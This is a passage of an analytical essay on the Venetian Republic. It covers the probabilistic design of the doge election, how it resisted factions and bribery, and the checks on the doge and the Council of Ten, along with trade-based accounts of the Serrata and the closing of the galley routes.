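| 5 | 10.2% | 61% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 80% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

Multiplying each probability by the chance beside it and adding the results gives about 23 percent, so a faction that would never win under simple majority would elect nearly one doge in four. A faction with two fifths of the electorate wins about 33 percent of the time, one with a fifth about 7 percent, and one with a tenth about 1 percent. Each of these chances is lower than the faction's share of the voters, so the procedure still favours the majority.

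A minority could also win concessions without winning the election. If it held three to six of the first nine seats, neither side had the seven votes it needed, so the two had to bargain. Either side could hold up the election until it got something it wanted, such as offices for its members, although no election of a doge ever stalled for good. With a minority of one third, bargaining would be necessary about 61 percent of the time. In an electorate of 480, the size of the Great Council in 1268, it would be more likely than not once the minority had 138 supporters.

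The 61 percent figure is more reliable than the 23 percent figure because it depends only on the lots and the threshold. The 23 percent figure also depends on what the factions do when deadlocked. A majority that bargained better could push the minority's chances well below 23 percent.

### Broad factions and bribery

The lottery also gave factions a reason to recruit beyond a bare majority. Mowbray and Gollmann suppose that a winning candidate divides a fixed reward among his supporters. With 480 voters and simple majority rule, the ideal faction has 241 members, since any more would only reduce each man's share. Under the Venetian procedure a narrow majority can easily lose, so a supporter's expected share is largest in a faction of 357, about three quarters of the electorate.

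The incentive is weaker than that figure suggests. If the winning faction splits a reward of 1,000 ducats equally, a supporter can expect about 2.1 ducats in a faction of 241, 2.4 in one of 357 and 2.1 if everybody joins. Under simple majority, he can expect 4.2 ducats in a faction of 241 and 2.8 in one of 357. The lottery therefore removes the strong incentive to keep a faction narrow, but adds only a mild one to make it broad. The calculation assumes that a doge can reward his friends, which Venetian law made difficult.

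Bribery can be analysed in the same way, because a bribed voter acts like a member of the briber's faction. Mowbray and Gollmann compared the Venetian procedure with simple majority and with a random ballot, in which every voter writes down a name and one slip drawn from an urn decides the election. Their formula gives the share of a large electorate that a briber must control, assuming that everyone else unites against him:

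| Chance of winning that the briber wants | Simple majority | Random ballot | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 23% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 77% |

A briber who would settle for less than an even chance of winning needs fewer votes under the Venetian procedure than under simple majority. He can buy a third of the voters and hope for luck, whereas under simple majority he would have wasted his money. But the Venetian procedure is much harder to corrupt if he wants to be nearly certain of winning. Controlling 51 percent of the votes guarantees a win under simple majority, but gives him only about a 52 percent chance under the Venetian procedure. A random ballot is easier to corrupt than the Venetian procedure for a briber who would settle for less than an even chance, and harder for one who wants more.

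A simple majority vote protects a ruling group better if it mainly fears a rich outsider with a few paid supporters, while the lottery is better if it fears a faction that already has most of the votes, because that faction could still lose.

The table applies only if the briber has to buy his votes before the lots are drawn. Once he knows who the first nine are, he needs to bribe only seven men. Isolating the electors was therefore as important as the lottery, since the lots could hide the electors' names only until the draw.

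### Finding a compromise candidate

Elections with many candidates are harder to analyse, so Mowbray and Gollmann simulated them. They gave every noble a random list of ten preferred candidates and assumed that each committee would choose the men whose lists were most similar to its own members'. For each of three sets of lists, they ran the election 10,000 times, varying only the lots. In each set, one candidate with only a small initial advantage won between 2,000 and 2,500 of the runs.

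The procedure may therefore have helped a divided electorate settle on one man. But extra rounds have different effects in the two models. In the two-faction model, more rounds help the minority candidate, whereas in the simulation, going from six rounds to eight helped the favourites. The lottery's effect depended on whether the nobles voted as disciplined blocs or looked for men who shared their views, and nobody has good records of how they voted in the early committees.

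### Lots combined with supermajorities

A supermajority rule can protect a minority without any lottery. If everybody votes and a candidate needs four fifths of the votes, a faction with more than one fifth can block any candidate. Molinari compared supermajority rules with drawing lots and studied what happens when an electorate uses both. Her model again has two factions. If neither reaches the threshold, each gets its candidate with a probability equal to its share of the seats.

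Under a supermajority rule alone, a minority's influence jumps at the threshold. If four fifths of the votes are needed, a faction of 19 percent has no influence, but a faction of 21 percent can force a negotiation and wins 21 percent of the time. A few voters who change sides can therefore make a great difference, so they are worth bribing. If lots choose the electors, the minority's chance of winning rises gradually with its size, and buying a few extra votes achieves less.

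Molinari then proves that requiring more votes to win in a committee chosen by lot never reduces the minority's chance of winning. Suppose nine men drawn from a large electorate choose the winner directly, and a faction has one third of the electorate. The faction wins about 14 percent of the time if five votes are enough, 27 percent if seven are needed, and 33 percent if the vote must be unanimous. That last figure equals the faction's share of the electorate and is the most it can get.

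A higher threshold prevents some victories that the minority would have won through a lucky draw, but it prevents more defeats, because a minority usually draws few seats. A small committee is better for a very small faction, which may not have enough members to fill the seats it would need in a large one. For bigger minorities, the effect of committee size depends on the threshold.

The drawback is more deadlock. Molinari points out that forcing rival clans to negotiate can lead to serious conflict if they are too hostile to agree. Molinari contrasts Venice with Genoa, where a rigid clan structure hindered cooperation.

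### Why 25 votes out of 41?

The final round used a lower threshold than the others. *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) argues that this threshold was well chosen, given the concern about voting cycles, in which every candidate would lose to some other candidate.

Suppose 14 of the 41 electors rank three candidates in the order A, B, C. Another 14 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 13 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 27 votes to 14, B beats C by 28 to 13, and C beats A by 27 to 14. Whoever becomes doge, at least 27 electors would have preferred the same other candidate, so they have a reason to reopen the question.

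In 1988 Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that a threshold of 64 percent prevents such cycles if the electorate is large and its opinions are not too polarised. At least one candidate is then safe, because no rival could get 64 percent of the votes against him. Venice's threshold of 25 votes out of 41 is only 61 percent, but 64 percent is the most the theorem requires, and a lower threshold is enough when voters disagree about fewer issues. Coggins and Perali conclude that the Venetian threshold is consistent with the theorem and contributed to the republic's stability.

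In the example above, all three majorities are larger than 25, so the Venetian threshold would not have prevented the cycle. The threshold can be relied on to prevent cycles only if the electors broadly agree, which is also when a cycle is least likely. Molinari, however, describes a nobility with two rival blocs, the old houses and the new houses, which often fought over the dogeship. The argument also requires a large electorate, and Venice had only forty-one electors.

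The threshold of 25 also has simpler explanations. It is three fifths of 41, rounded up, and one more than 24, the number of families that by tradition had founded Venice. Because each family could have only one elector, as Mowbray and Gollmann note, a doge would have needed at least one vote from outside those families. The Venetians could easily have chosen a good threshold for either reason without knowing anything about cycles.

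### Tactics and fraud

The best-known case of alleged manipulation is the election of Francesco Foscari in 1423. Foscari was an outsider, and many expected the admiral Pietro Loredan to win. In the ninth ballot of the last round, 17 of the 41 electors approved Foscari, and in the tenth 26 did, one more than he needed. His opponents said that his supporters had spent the earlier ballots voting for a man nobody wanted, which drew other electors towards Foscari, and had then suddenly switched to Foscari themselves.

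Nobody has proved this. A jump of nine votes in one ballot suggests coordination, but an ordinary bargain between two groups of electors would look the same.

The order of voting probably made such tactics easier. In 1268 the electors considered the candidates one at a time, so an elector who approved an acceptable candidate risked electing him before his own favourite came up. The Venetians later voted on all the candidates at once, which removes this reason to withhold approval. Mowbray and Gollmann presume that this change came after 1423, and speculate that Loredan might have won if it had come earlier.

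The lots had a weak point of their own in the boy who drew them, the *balotino*. He was supposed to be chosen at random. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed at St Mark's Basilica and took the first boy he saw afterwards. Since everybody knew the time and place, a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him there. Mowbray and Gollmann found this weakness by studying the rules, and they cite no election in which anyone exploited it. They suggest choosing the place at the last minute and letting nobles object to a suspicious boy.

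Serious fraud occurred at least once. Da Mosto records that in 1676 the Great Council refused to confirm the election of Giovanni Sagredo because of fraud in the voting. Since 1538, each of the final 41 electors had needed the council's approval, which gave it some control over the process. Molinari says serious scandals were rare and came mainly in the republic's years of decline, but successful fraud would have left little trace.

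### Which families won

The lottery did not spread the office widely. The 75 doges elected under the 1268 procedure shared 44 surnames, and 70 of these doges came from families that already sat in the Great Council in 1297, when the Serrata began to close it to newcomers. About 206 families sat in the council then, and more than a fifth of them had died out by 1400. Mowbray and Gollmann count 532 families that sat in it at some point between 1297 and 1797. The 300 or more that joined after 1297 therefore produced only five doges. They had fewer elections to win, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

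On the other hand, no family made the office hereditary. After 1268, a doge succeeded a member of his own family only twice, and both times the two men were brothers. Before 1268, seven of 43 doges had come from the previous doge's family, including six sons who succeeded their fathers. But the lottery explains little of this change. In the middle of the eleventh century, the Venetians stopped letting doges appoint a co-ruler, and no doge's relative succeeded him between then and 1268.

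The history of the two blocs is harder to reconcile with the claim that the procedure protected minorities. No member of the old houses became doge between 1382 and 1612, a run of 29 elections. If the old houses had one third of the votes and a 23 percent chance of winning each election, the chance of losing all 29 would be about one in 2,000. With one fifth of the votes, it would be about one in nine. So the old houses may have been a small minority. If they weren't, the new houses must have shut them out during the bargaining. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes the seats are divided in proportion.

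### Did the election need ten rounds?

Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that much of the complexity was "security theatre", meaning public precautions that make people feel safer without making them safer. They do not mean this as a criticism, because a long ritual let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner, and it reassured foreign merchants that Venice was stable. Days of processions and parties followed each election. A sixteenth-century engraving of the annual Palm Sunday parade shows the *balotino* walking beside the Grand Chancellor in what looks like a special costume.

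Their best evidence is that a simpler procedure would have worked almost as well. In their seven-round version, nine men are drawn by lot and elect 45 others. These two steps are repeated twice, each time drawing the nine from the previous 45, and the last 45 elect the doge. Every vote before the last requires seven of the nine. The chance that a minority's candidate becomes doge and the share of voters a briber needs each differ by less than 0.001 from those in the real procedure.

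But this shows only that three rounds were unnecessary, and one of the three has a practical explanation. 480 balls would have been hard to mix properly in an urn, so drawing thirty and then nine was probably fairer than drawing nine directly. The other two rounds were one extra lot and one extra vote.

In the two-faction model, repetition somewhat improved a minority's chances. If the first forty men had elected the doge themselves by simple majority, a faction of one third would have won about 14 percent of the time instead of 23 percent. But Molinari's formula suggests that the Venetians could have protected minorities without repetition. If nine men chosen by lot had elected the doge, with seven votes required, the same faction would have won about 27 percent of the time. The Venetians used a similar method for other offices. From 1273, they drew forty men by lot and then nine of the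 forty, and the nine elected each magistrate with six votes. They later made these elections more elaborate too.

The extra rounds may have had effects that neither model measures. A Cato Institute commentary argues that members of the early committees could not predict how their choices would affect the result, so they had little reason to vote strategically. This is plausible if loyalties were loose, but a man who knew which nobles belonged to his faction could send them on to the next round. A better reason for the long process is that it gave people time to change their minds or make alliances, and made 41 men from different families responsible for the choice.

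The ceremonial explanation is therefore reasonable, but the mathematics gives little reason to prefer it to the alternative that the Venetians kept adding safeguards by trial and error. They could not have calculated that seven rounds would be enough, because nobody in the thirteenth century understood probability that well.

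## What restrained the doge and other Venetian officials once in office?

A doge normally held office for life, so the nobles could not rely on the next election to correct a bad choice. They limited what he could do alone, had officials check one another, and kept a court that could punish any noble, including the doge.

### The oath and the six councillors

Every new doge swore an oath of office, the *promissione*, which set out what he could not do. The oldest surviving oath, from 1193, already barred Enrico Dandolo from writing directly to foreign princes and from meddling in the choice of the patriarch, the city's senior churchman. In 1229 the nobles set up a commission of five "correctors" to revise the text between reigns, when there was no sitting doge to resist new limits. The next doge had to swear to whatever the correctors had written. The oath grew from 108 pages for Marino Grimani,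 elected in 1595, to 301 pages for Ludovico Manin, the last doge, in 1789.

The restrictions extended to the doge's family. From 1473 his sons and grandsons could not sit on any council except the Great Council, and the nobles relaxed this rule only slightly in 1763. A family that won the dogeship therefore gave up other offices while one of its members was doge.

An oath restrains a ruler only if somebody enforces it. In Venice this was first of all the job of six ducal councillors, one from each district of the city. The Great Council elected them for a year, penalised anyone who refused to serve, and barred them from returning for at least a year afterwards. The doge's decisions had no force unless four of the six agreed. The councillors could govern without him, and they swore to oppose him if he tried to override the other councils' decisions. Any one of them could summon the Great Council.

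The doge also could not open official dispatches unless his councillors were present. A leader who reads dispatches alone can misrepresent them to his colleagues. The rule gave the councillors the kind of information that makes a council useful in the Boix and Svolik model.

### Short terms and overlapping boards

Most other officials served only briefly. *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity* (González de Lara, Greif and Jha, 2008) describes how the nobles divided the administration among many interlocking councils, whose members served short terms and could not serve two in a row.

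The boards had overlapping powers, so each had others watching it. In overseas trade, for example, three Consuls of the Merchants looked after the safety of voyages and judged commercial disputes. But the Signoria (the doge, his six councillors and the three heads of a high court called the Forty) chose the fleet commanders and could send a case to a higher court. If a board broke its own statutes, the state attorneys (*avogadori di comun*) could suspend its proceedings and call the Great Council to hear the charges. The heads of the Forty could prosecute the attorneys for neglecting their duty, and the Great Council made the final decision.

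The state attorneys also examined every official's conduct at the end of his term, and other office holders had a legal duty to report any wrongdoing they saw. An official caught taking public money had three days to repay it plus a fine of half the amount. He could never hold that office again, and if he had taken a lot, he could never hold any office. Even the doge's conduct came under review after his reign, which for nearly all doges meant after their death. From 1400 a living doge could also face legal proceedings.

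Short terms probably made the reviews more effective. Someone who keeps a post for twenty years has that long to hide what he has done, but a Venetian official soon handed his records to a successor and needed a clean reputation to win his next post. Officers who enforced regulations also received part of the fines, so they gained from catching violators.

The ban on consecutive terms left officials with less experience in their posts, and the nobles reduced this problem by moving from one office to another. But these moves also weakened the ban, because a small set of men could exchange the best posts among themselves. By the Renaissance, an inner circle was doing this with seats on the Council of Ten and in the cabinet.

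### The Council of Ten

In 1310 two nobles, Bajamonte Tiepolo and Marco Querini, led a failed plot to overthrow Doge Pietro Gradenigo. The other nobles razed Tiepolo's house but went no further than exiling him, because they feared that a harsher sentence would start a civil war. They also created the Council of Ten to investigate the plot. The council was meant to be temporary but lasted until the end of the republic. It dealt with threats to the state, could exile or execute nobles, and eventually ran the republic's spies.

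The nobles knew they had given ten men the power to kill any of them, so the Great Council elected the Ten for only a year, barred immediate re-election, and allowed no two members from the same family. Three members served as heads for a month at a time and could not leave the doge's palace while they did, which made them harder to bribe. When the Ten sat as a court, the doge and his six councillors joined them, making seventeen judges, according to History Walks Venice's *State institutions of the Republic of Venice*. The ten could outvote the other seven only if nearly all ten agreed.

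Even with these rules, members of the Ten swore an oath of secrecy. Anyone could accuse a fellow Venetian by dropping a note into one of the stone lions' mouths around the city. The Ten investigated only accusations it found credible, but outsiders could not check its judgement.

### Marin Falier's plot, 1355

Marin Falier, the doge who tried to overthrow the system, had been one of the heads of the Ten in 1315. In 1320 he and a colleague had the task of arranging the murder of Tiepolo and another plotter who was still at large. He became doge in 1354, when he was about eighty. Genoa defeated the Venetian fleet the same year, and many commoners blamed the nobles.

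Falier and his allies planned to kill the leading nobles on 15 April 1355 and proclaim him prince of Venice. They organised the plot badly, and some conspirators talked. The Council of Ten arrested the ringleaders and posted armed guards all over the city. Falier pleaded guilty. The Ten, which he had once led, sentenced him to death, and he was beheaded on 17 April after seven months in office. Ten accomplices were hanged from the palace. In the hall of the Great Council, a painted black shroud still fills the place where his portrait would have been.

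Nobody knows exactly why Falier did it. In the traditional story, a young noble had insulted his wife and was punished lightly. Some modern historians think that Falier had seen strong autocrats abroad and concluded that Venice needed one after its defeat. The historian Frederic Lane suspected that Falier was acting for a war party that opposed peace with Genoa.

Falier's office gave him very little power he could use to stage a coup. His orders had no force unless four councillors agreed, so he had to recruit outside the government, and any recruit might inform on him. He targeted members of the great families. According to González de Lara and colleagues, doges who tried to become dictators usually did this instead of trying to subdue the population, because the families were the ones who could stop them.

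The 1355 plot failed because of loose talk, which is weak evidence that the constitution worked, since a better organiser might have succeeded. Stronger evidence is that no doge tried again in the republic's remaining 442 years, although by then the office gave him less power to build on. After 1355 an executioner with a sword walked behind the doge in official processions as a warning to him.

### Francesco Foscari's removal, 1457

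A century later, the Ten had itself become a danger. Because it was small and could decide quickly, other bodies kept sending it ordinary business, and by 1457 it had almost unlimited authority over the government. That year it removed a doge who had not tried to seize power.

Francesco Foscari took office in 1423 at 50 and reigned for 34 years, longer than any other doge. The Ten had repeatedly banished his son Jacopo, who died in exile early in 1457. Foscari then largely withdrew from business, and in October the Ten forced him to abdicate. He received a pension for life and died a few days later. According to Merelo's *It's a Doges' Life*, a 2022 draft on how long doges served, he was the only doge after the Serrata whom the nobles forced to abdicate.

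This can be read as a success. A ruling group peacefully replaced a leader who was no longer doing his job, despite his 34 years to entrench himself. But the Great Council did not vote on the removal, and enemies of the Foscari family chose the next doge, Pasquale Malipiero. The Ten may have been settling a feud, since their power to remove a bad leader also allowed them to remove one they merely disliked.

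The nobles responded in 1458 with several laws limiting the Ten's powers, and they had to keep working to restrain it afterward. Until 1582 the Ten sat with an additional group of about fifteen to twenty men, which made it look more like a rival government than a court. In 1539 the Ten set up the State Inquisitors, three judges who had the same authority as the whole council and could try people for treason in secret on weak evidence. From 1624 the Ten also prosecuted all crimes involving the private lives of nobles.

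The nobles reduced the Council of Ten's powers but never abolished it, presumably because they still wanted protection against another plot like Doge Falier's. Their best safeguard against the Ten itself was probably its annual election, which let the Great Council peacefully replace all ten members within a year. The election worked less well if the same inner circle kept rotating through the seats, and secrecy made it hard for voters to judge what the outgoing members had done.

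### Electing old men

Foscari's reign was unusually long. The nobles generally chose elderly doges, whose age limited their time in power without a formal term limit. Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2018), in *Long Live the King?*, argue that this was deliberate and had advantages over a written limit. Death ends a reign even when the ruler is powerful enough to abolish a written limit. Electors can also adjust the expected length of a reign by choosing a younger or older man. And a ruler who expects to serve for life has less reason than one with a fixed term to grab what he can while in office.

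The figures show that reigns did become shorter, but researchers disagree about when:

| Study | Dividing year | Average reign before | Average reign after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 1172 | 13.2 years | 7.6 years |
| Merelo | 1329 | 10.9 years | 6.8 years |

Merelo, who also supplies the figures for the other study, used a statistical test to find where a series changes most clearly. That point was the election of Francesco Dandolo in 1329. There was no significant change around 1172.

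Combining the two sets of averages supports the later date. An average of 7.6 years from 1172 to 1797 implies about 82 doges, and an average of 6.8 years from 1329 implies about 69. That leaves 13 doges for the 157 years between 1172 and 1329, or about twelve years each, which is much closer to the old average than to the new one. Thirteen reigns are too few to fix the year at exactly 1329, however. *Using dogesr to work with Venetian doges tenures*, an analysis of Merelo's data, uses 1297 as the dividing line instead.

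The disagreement is also smaller than it first seemed. A reviewer of *It's a Doge's Life* (Merelo, 2023) objected that Smith and colleagues had never clearly called 1172 the turning point, and Merelo accepted that the two studies complement each other. The early averages also need some caution, because murder and revolt cut many of the first reigns short.

Merelo thinks the nobles elected old men as doge for a reason that arose only once the Serrata had closed the ruling class. With fewer families competing, short reigns meant that each could expect its turn sooner, and a powerful family that had lost an election would rather wait than risk a coup. If the nobles had wanted to stop doges from becoming entrenched, they might have started electing old men soon after 1172, when they had just taken control of the election following a doge's assassination.

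Few families could probably have reasoned this way. Merelo puts the number of eligible families after the Serrata at about two dozen. If they had taken equal turns, each would have waited about 160 years between doges, even with the shorter reigns. With the roughly 200 families that actually sat in the Great Council, the wait would have been about 1,400 years. The explanation works better for the few men who were serious contenders at any one time. Over thirty years, a man could expect four or five elections with the shorter reigns, but fewer than three with the longer ones. But this reasoning still does not explain why the old houses put up with losing every election between 1382 and 1612.

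One piece of evidence for the other explanation is hard to dismiss. According to Merelo, Smith and colleagues found that the nobles elected younger doges in wartime. If doges had been old only because it took decades to rise through so many short offices, there would be no obvious reason for their age to depend on war. The electors seem to have weighed the danger of a long reign against the need for an energetic commander.

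Old age is an unreliable restraint, though. Foscari lived to 84, and Falier attempted his coup at 80. The risk of death may also deter an old man less, because he has fewer years to lose.

### Why would officials refuse to help a usurper?

All these rules depended on people willing to enforce them. The councillors had to withhold their consent, the attorneys had to prosecute, and the guards had to obey the Ten rather than the doge. González de Lara and colleagues offer a general theory of why they would.

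The theory starts from the fact that a ruler needs other people to collect taxes, judge cases and command troops. In this theory, these "administrators" include feudal lords, cities and militias as well as officials. Administrators who can refuse an order have power over the ruler, and they are better placed to use it than ordinary citizens, who face the whole state when they rebel. A fleet commander who rebels, for example, deprives the state of the fleet it could have used against him.

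On this view, a constitution records who has this power. González de Lara and colleagues contrast this theory with the idea, associated with the political scientist Barry Weingast, that constitutions work because citizens can use them to judge when to rise up together. They point out that the early doges had no formal limits on their power. A handful of great clans with their own resources stopped the doges from becoming dictators, and those clans later turned their influence into seats on councils.

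The leading families then split the administration into so many short-term posts that no family controlled much of it. A clan's private strength mattered less and less, because a noble's influence now came from offices he held for a year or so before his rivals took them over. The clans declined, and their members became a single class with a shared interest in the system.

That interest was partly financial. In *Self-Enforcing, Public-Order Institutions for Contract Enforcement*, González De Lara argues that Venice's growth depended on people investing large sums in risky trading voyages, which they would do only if institutions protected their money. A doge who could seize property at will would have threatened the fortunes of the men he needed for a coup.

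Dividing the administration can leave no single official able to stop a usurper, so each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 50 by joining one that fails. If he refuses to join, he loses 20 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. Joining is his better choice only if he thinks the chance of success is above 62.5 percent. If the usurper threatens to execute anyone who refuses, so that the officer loses 100 by refusing to join a successful coup, that threshold falls to about 31 percent.

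These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that an official who can refuse to join a coup won't necessarily do so. If everyone expects the coup to fail, everyone refuses and it fails, but they may all join if they expect it to succeed. González de Lara and colleagues accept this, writing that a usurper in Venice would have struggled to persuade enough administrators to cooperate when each believed that the others would not. Their theory therefore still leaves a problem of acting together, but for a smaller group whose members know one another and meet every week, rather than for a large population.

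The Venetian evidence has a more basic weakness. The main sign that the great clans had administrative power is that they stopped the doges, so it cannot really show that this power caused the restraint. The English case gives some independent support for the idea that administrative power restrains rulers. Interest rates and land prices barely moved during the Civil War of the 1640s, which suggests that property owners did not expect a royal victory to ruin them. González de Lara and colleagues think the owners felt safe because the king could not govern without them.

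The same theory predicts that people the rulers do not need will get little protection. In Venice the nobles still needed commoners to serve in the navy and army, and they arranged overseas trade so that commoners gained from it too. But once the nobles became a cohesive class, they were better able to impose their will on everyone else, and they made membership of the Great Council hereditary. England's Parliament later violated the property rights of people it did not represent.

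Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that a small clique did not take over until the late Renaissance, because the constitution gave nobles reasons to monitor one another. Without those reasons, one would expect a takeover, since free riding should have been a serious problem in such a large ruling class. The simplest such incentive was the bonus from fines, which gave officers a reason to uncover fraud even if they lacked public spirit.

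The two accounts are fairly compatible. Administrative power explains why nobles could stop an abuse, and incentives to monitor explain why one of them would try. The late date for the clique is also about when the Ten was strongest, so monitoring seems to have worked least well on the Ten, which did most of the monitoring in secret.

### The mint

The Venetian mint, the Zecca, shows how such incentives could protect the rule against debasing the currency. A government debases its coins by putting less silver or gold in them while keeping their face value. It can then make more coins from the same metal and keep the difference. Many medieval and early modern rulers did this. Between 1542 and 1551, Henry VIII and his successor cut the silver in an English pound from 6.4 ounces to less than one. At the peak, the English mint's profits provided a quarter of the crown's revenue.

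Venice had the same opportunity. Its mint already made a profit coining money honestly, and by 1285 gold coinage earned the state a net 2.2 percent over the cost of the metal, according to Biblioteca Nazionale Marciana's *The mint*. Yet the Venetian currency stayed relatively stable for centuries, and the nobles had three reasons to keep it stable.

First, the nobles who ran Venice were also its creditors, because the state financed its wars partly through forced loans from its richer citizens. If the state cut the silver in its coins by a fifth, a noble owed 100 coins in interest would still receive 100, but they would contain only as much silver as 80 of the old ones. A king could debase his coinage at his lenders' expense, but the Venetian nobles would have borne the loss themselves.

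Venice's rulers also lived by trade. Merchants abroad accepted Venetian coins because they trusted the metal content, and by 1400 the coins circulated from London to Yemen. Florence too had a merchant oligarchy, but many of the leading Florentines were manufacturers who paid their workers in silver, and a statute prevented wages from being fixed in gold. These employers stood to gain from debasing the silver, because it lowered the real value of the wages they paid. Whether merchant rulers protected a currency evidently depended on what kind of business they were in.

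The third reason was that the nobles staffed the mint by turn-taking, in which several men are elected to the same office for the same term but only one is in charge at a time. A mintmaster who put too little silver in the coins would soon have to hand over to a colleague. If the colleague kept quiet, he risked taking the blame when his own turn ended. Turn-taking therefore gives much of the protection of very short terms without the trouble of constant elections. It also lets rival factions share a post that neither would trust the other to hold alone. Its drawback is that each man may drop what the last one started.

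The protection eventually failed. According to Bossone's *Venetian lessons for today's central bankers*, the republic kept money loose and let its currency weaken between 1619 and 1666 to help manage a growing debt. This counts against the idea that nobles who held the debt would always defend the coinage. One possible explanation is that nobles also paid taxes. A noble with bonds loses more from a weaker currency than he saves in tax when the debt is small, but when it is very large, repaying it in sound money could require taxes that cost him more than his bonds are worth, so he may prefer the weaker currency.

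## Did these devices cause Venice's long stability?

Several scholars think the Venetian rules helped keep the republic stable. Coggins and Perali credit the supermajority needed to elect a doge, and Molinari says more cautiously that the election rules "may have contributed". According to a Cato Institute commentary, the historian Thomas Madden thinks Venetian institutions prevented both tyranny and mob rule. These arguments show how the rules could have helped, but we can't tell whether they did without knowing what would have happened in their absence.

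People also study Venice because it survived, and a state that survived by luck can look well designed. Venice had at least three lucky escapes. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono forced his way into the Great Council with eleven associates, while armed supporters waited outside. Someone had overheard the plan, and the nobles executed all twelve that night. In 1310 a defector gave away the Tiepolo and Querini plot, and a storm stopped the two groups of rebels from coordinating. Loose talk ruined Falier's plot in 1355. If each plot had an even chance of success, a republic would survive all three one time in eight, whatever its constitution.

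### How trade limited the doge

In *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), the most detailed account of why Venice's constitution changed, Puga and Trefler give little credit to clever rules. They argue that long-distance trade changed who was rich in Venice, and that the newly rich then changed the constitution to suit themselves.

Every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and most belonged to one of three dynasties. Trade with the eastern Mediterranean grew after Byzantium retook Crete and Cyprus in the 960s, and many Venetians made money. Puga and Trefler trace these Venetians through the men who endorsed the doges' documents, a sign of high standing. The number of endorsers rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59 percent of the names came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

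In 1032 a silk merchant, Domenico Flabanico, became doge. From then on, doges could not appoint their successors and had to accept the decisions of two judges. Trade grew faster after 1082, when Byzantium gave Venice duty-free access to 23 ports in return for the help of its fleet. Doge Vitale II Michiel was murdered after failing to free 10,000 Venetian hostages in Byzantium, and the leading merchants then set up the Great Council in 1172.

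Both changes came well before the lottery of 1268. But the break with family rule was incomplete, because the Michiel family, counting one son-in-law, held the office of doge for 53 of the 75 years before 1171.

The merchants were numerous as well as rich, partly because of a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied money or goods, and a travelling merchant took them abroad to trade. Usually the merchant kept a quarter of the profit, while the investor took the rest and bore any loss, up to the amount he had put in. So a poor man could trade with someone else's capital. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed for Constantinople in 1199 with 300 pounds of another man's pennies. By 1207 he was a councillor to the Venetian governor there and was investing in other people's voyages.

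### The Serrata

This mobility also hurt established families, because new men kept taking their seats. Puga and Trefler measured the losses using the Great Council's surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296. The lists contain 8,178 legible names, but they cover about 20 sessions, each lasting one year and seating some 415 members, so many of the names must belong to men who served more than once.

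In the 1260s, 162 families sat on the council, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 had no seats left, and 50 new families held 13 percent. Even great families lost ground, including the Falier, who fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

Four motions to restrict entry to the Great Council failed between 1286 and 1296. A motion that passed on 28 February 1297 began the Serrata. A man who had sat in the council during the previous four years needed only 12 votes from the Forty to return, while outsiders faced higher barriers. From 1310 a new member needed 30 votes from the Forty and the support of two thirds of the council. In 1323 membership became fully hereditary.

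The council more than doubled in size even as it was closing, to around 950 members. Of the 257 families in it by 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the Serrata. Puga and Trefler explain this with a model in which outsiders revolt if they can win, and each council member is stronger than each outsider because members control the state.

Suppose that each member is as strong as three outsiders, and that 60 percent of the population are too poor ever to hope for a seat. Closing the council harms only the outsiders who could have hoped for one. Members can therefore close it safely once they make up 10 percent of the population, because their strength then matches that of the 30 percent who lose out. But closing trade to outsiders harms the poor as well, so members need to make up 25 percent of the population to match the other 75 percent. To reach that share, they first have to win over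 their most dangerous rivals by giving them seats.

These percentages are only an illustration, and Venetian nobles were never close to a quarter of the population. But the order of events matches what happened in Venice, where the nobles restricted entry to the council, admitted many rich newcomers, and then restricted trade.

### Closing the best trade routes

In the 1320s the state took over the merchant galleys, which carried silk, spices and bullion, and began to auction their voyages only to nobles. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. To see who lost from these changes, Puga and Trefler searched 2,833 commercial documents, found 381 *colleganza* contracts, and checked whether the merchants' families had ever sat in the Great Council.

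| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1240 | 142 | 46% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The last drop is less certain than it looks because all 34 of the latest contracts come from a single notary, the priest Felice de Merlis. Among his contracts alone, the share involving commoners fell from 16 percent (7 of 44) in 1317–1323 to 3 percent. With so few contracts, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. The ban on commoners bidding for galleys is stronger evidence that the nobles closed the best routes to them.

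The profits later became concentrated among fewer nobles too. Around 1380, two thirds of noble families took part in the galley trade. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty men from seventeen families owned 38 percent of all galley shares. Families increasingly raised the capital through marriage alliances, so Puga and Trefler analysed 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599. The best-connected tenth of families in the 1400s all came from the quarter of families that had held the most seats before the Serrata.

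This is good evidence about who ruled Venice and why they shut others out, but much weaker evidence about why the rulers did not fight one another. Puga and Trefler leave rivalry between clans to other scholars. Their account also raises the possibility that the rules did not cause the stability. If many merchants of similar wealth were strong enough to limit the doge in 1032 and 1172, the same balance of power could have produced both.

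### Other reasons for the calm

Trade gave the nobles a lot of income to share, but they shared it unevenly. After the plague of 1348 and the wars with Genoa, many of them were poor, and poor nobles might have joined a revolt. The state gave them paid posts. In 1367 the Great Council passed a law requiring its approval for every candidate for a government job, though the richest families resisted and it passed only on the fifth vote. Further laws between 1380 and 1420 reserved particular jobs for poor nobles. Shared income is therefore only partly a rival explanation, since the poor nobles got their share by voting in the council.

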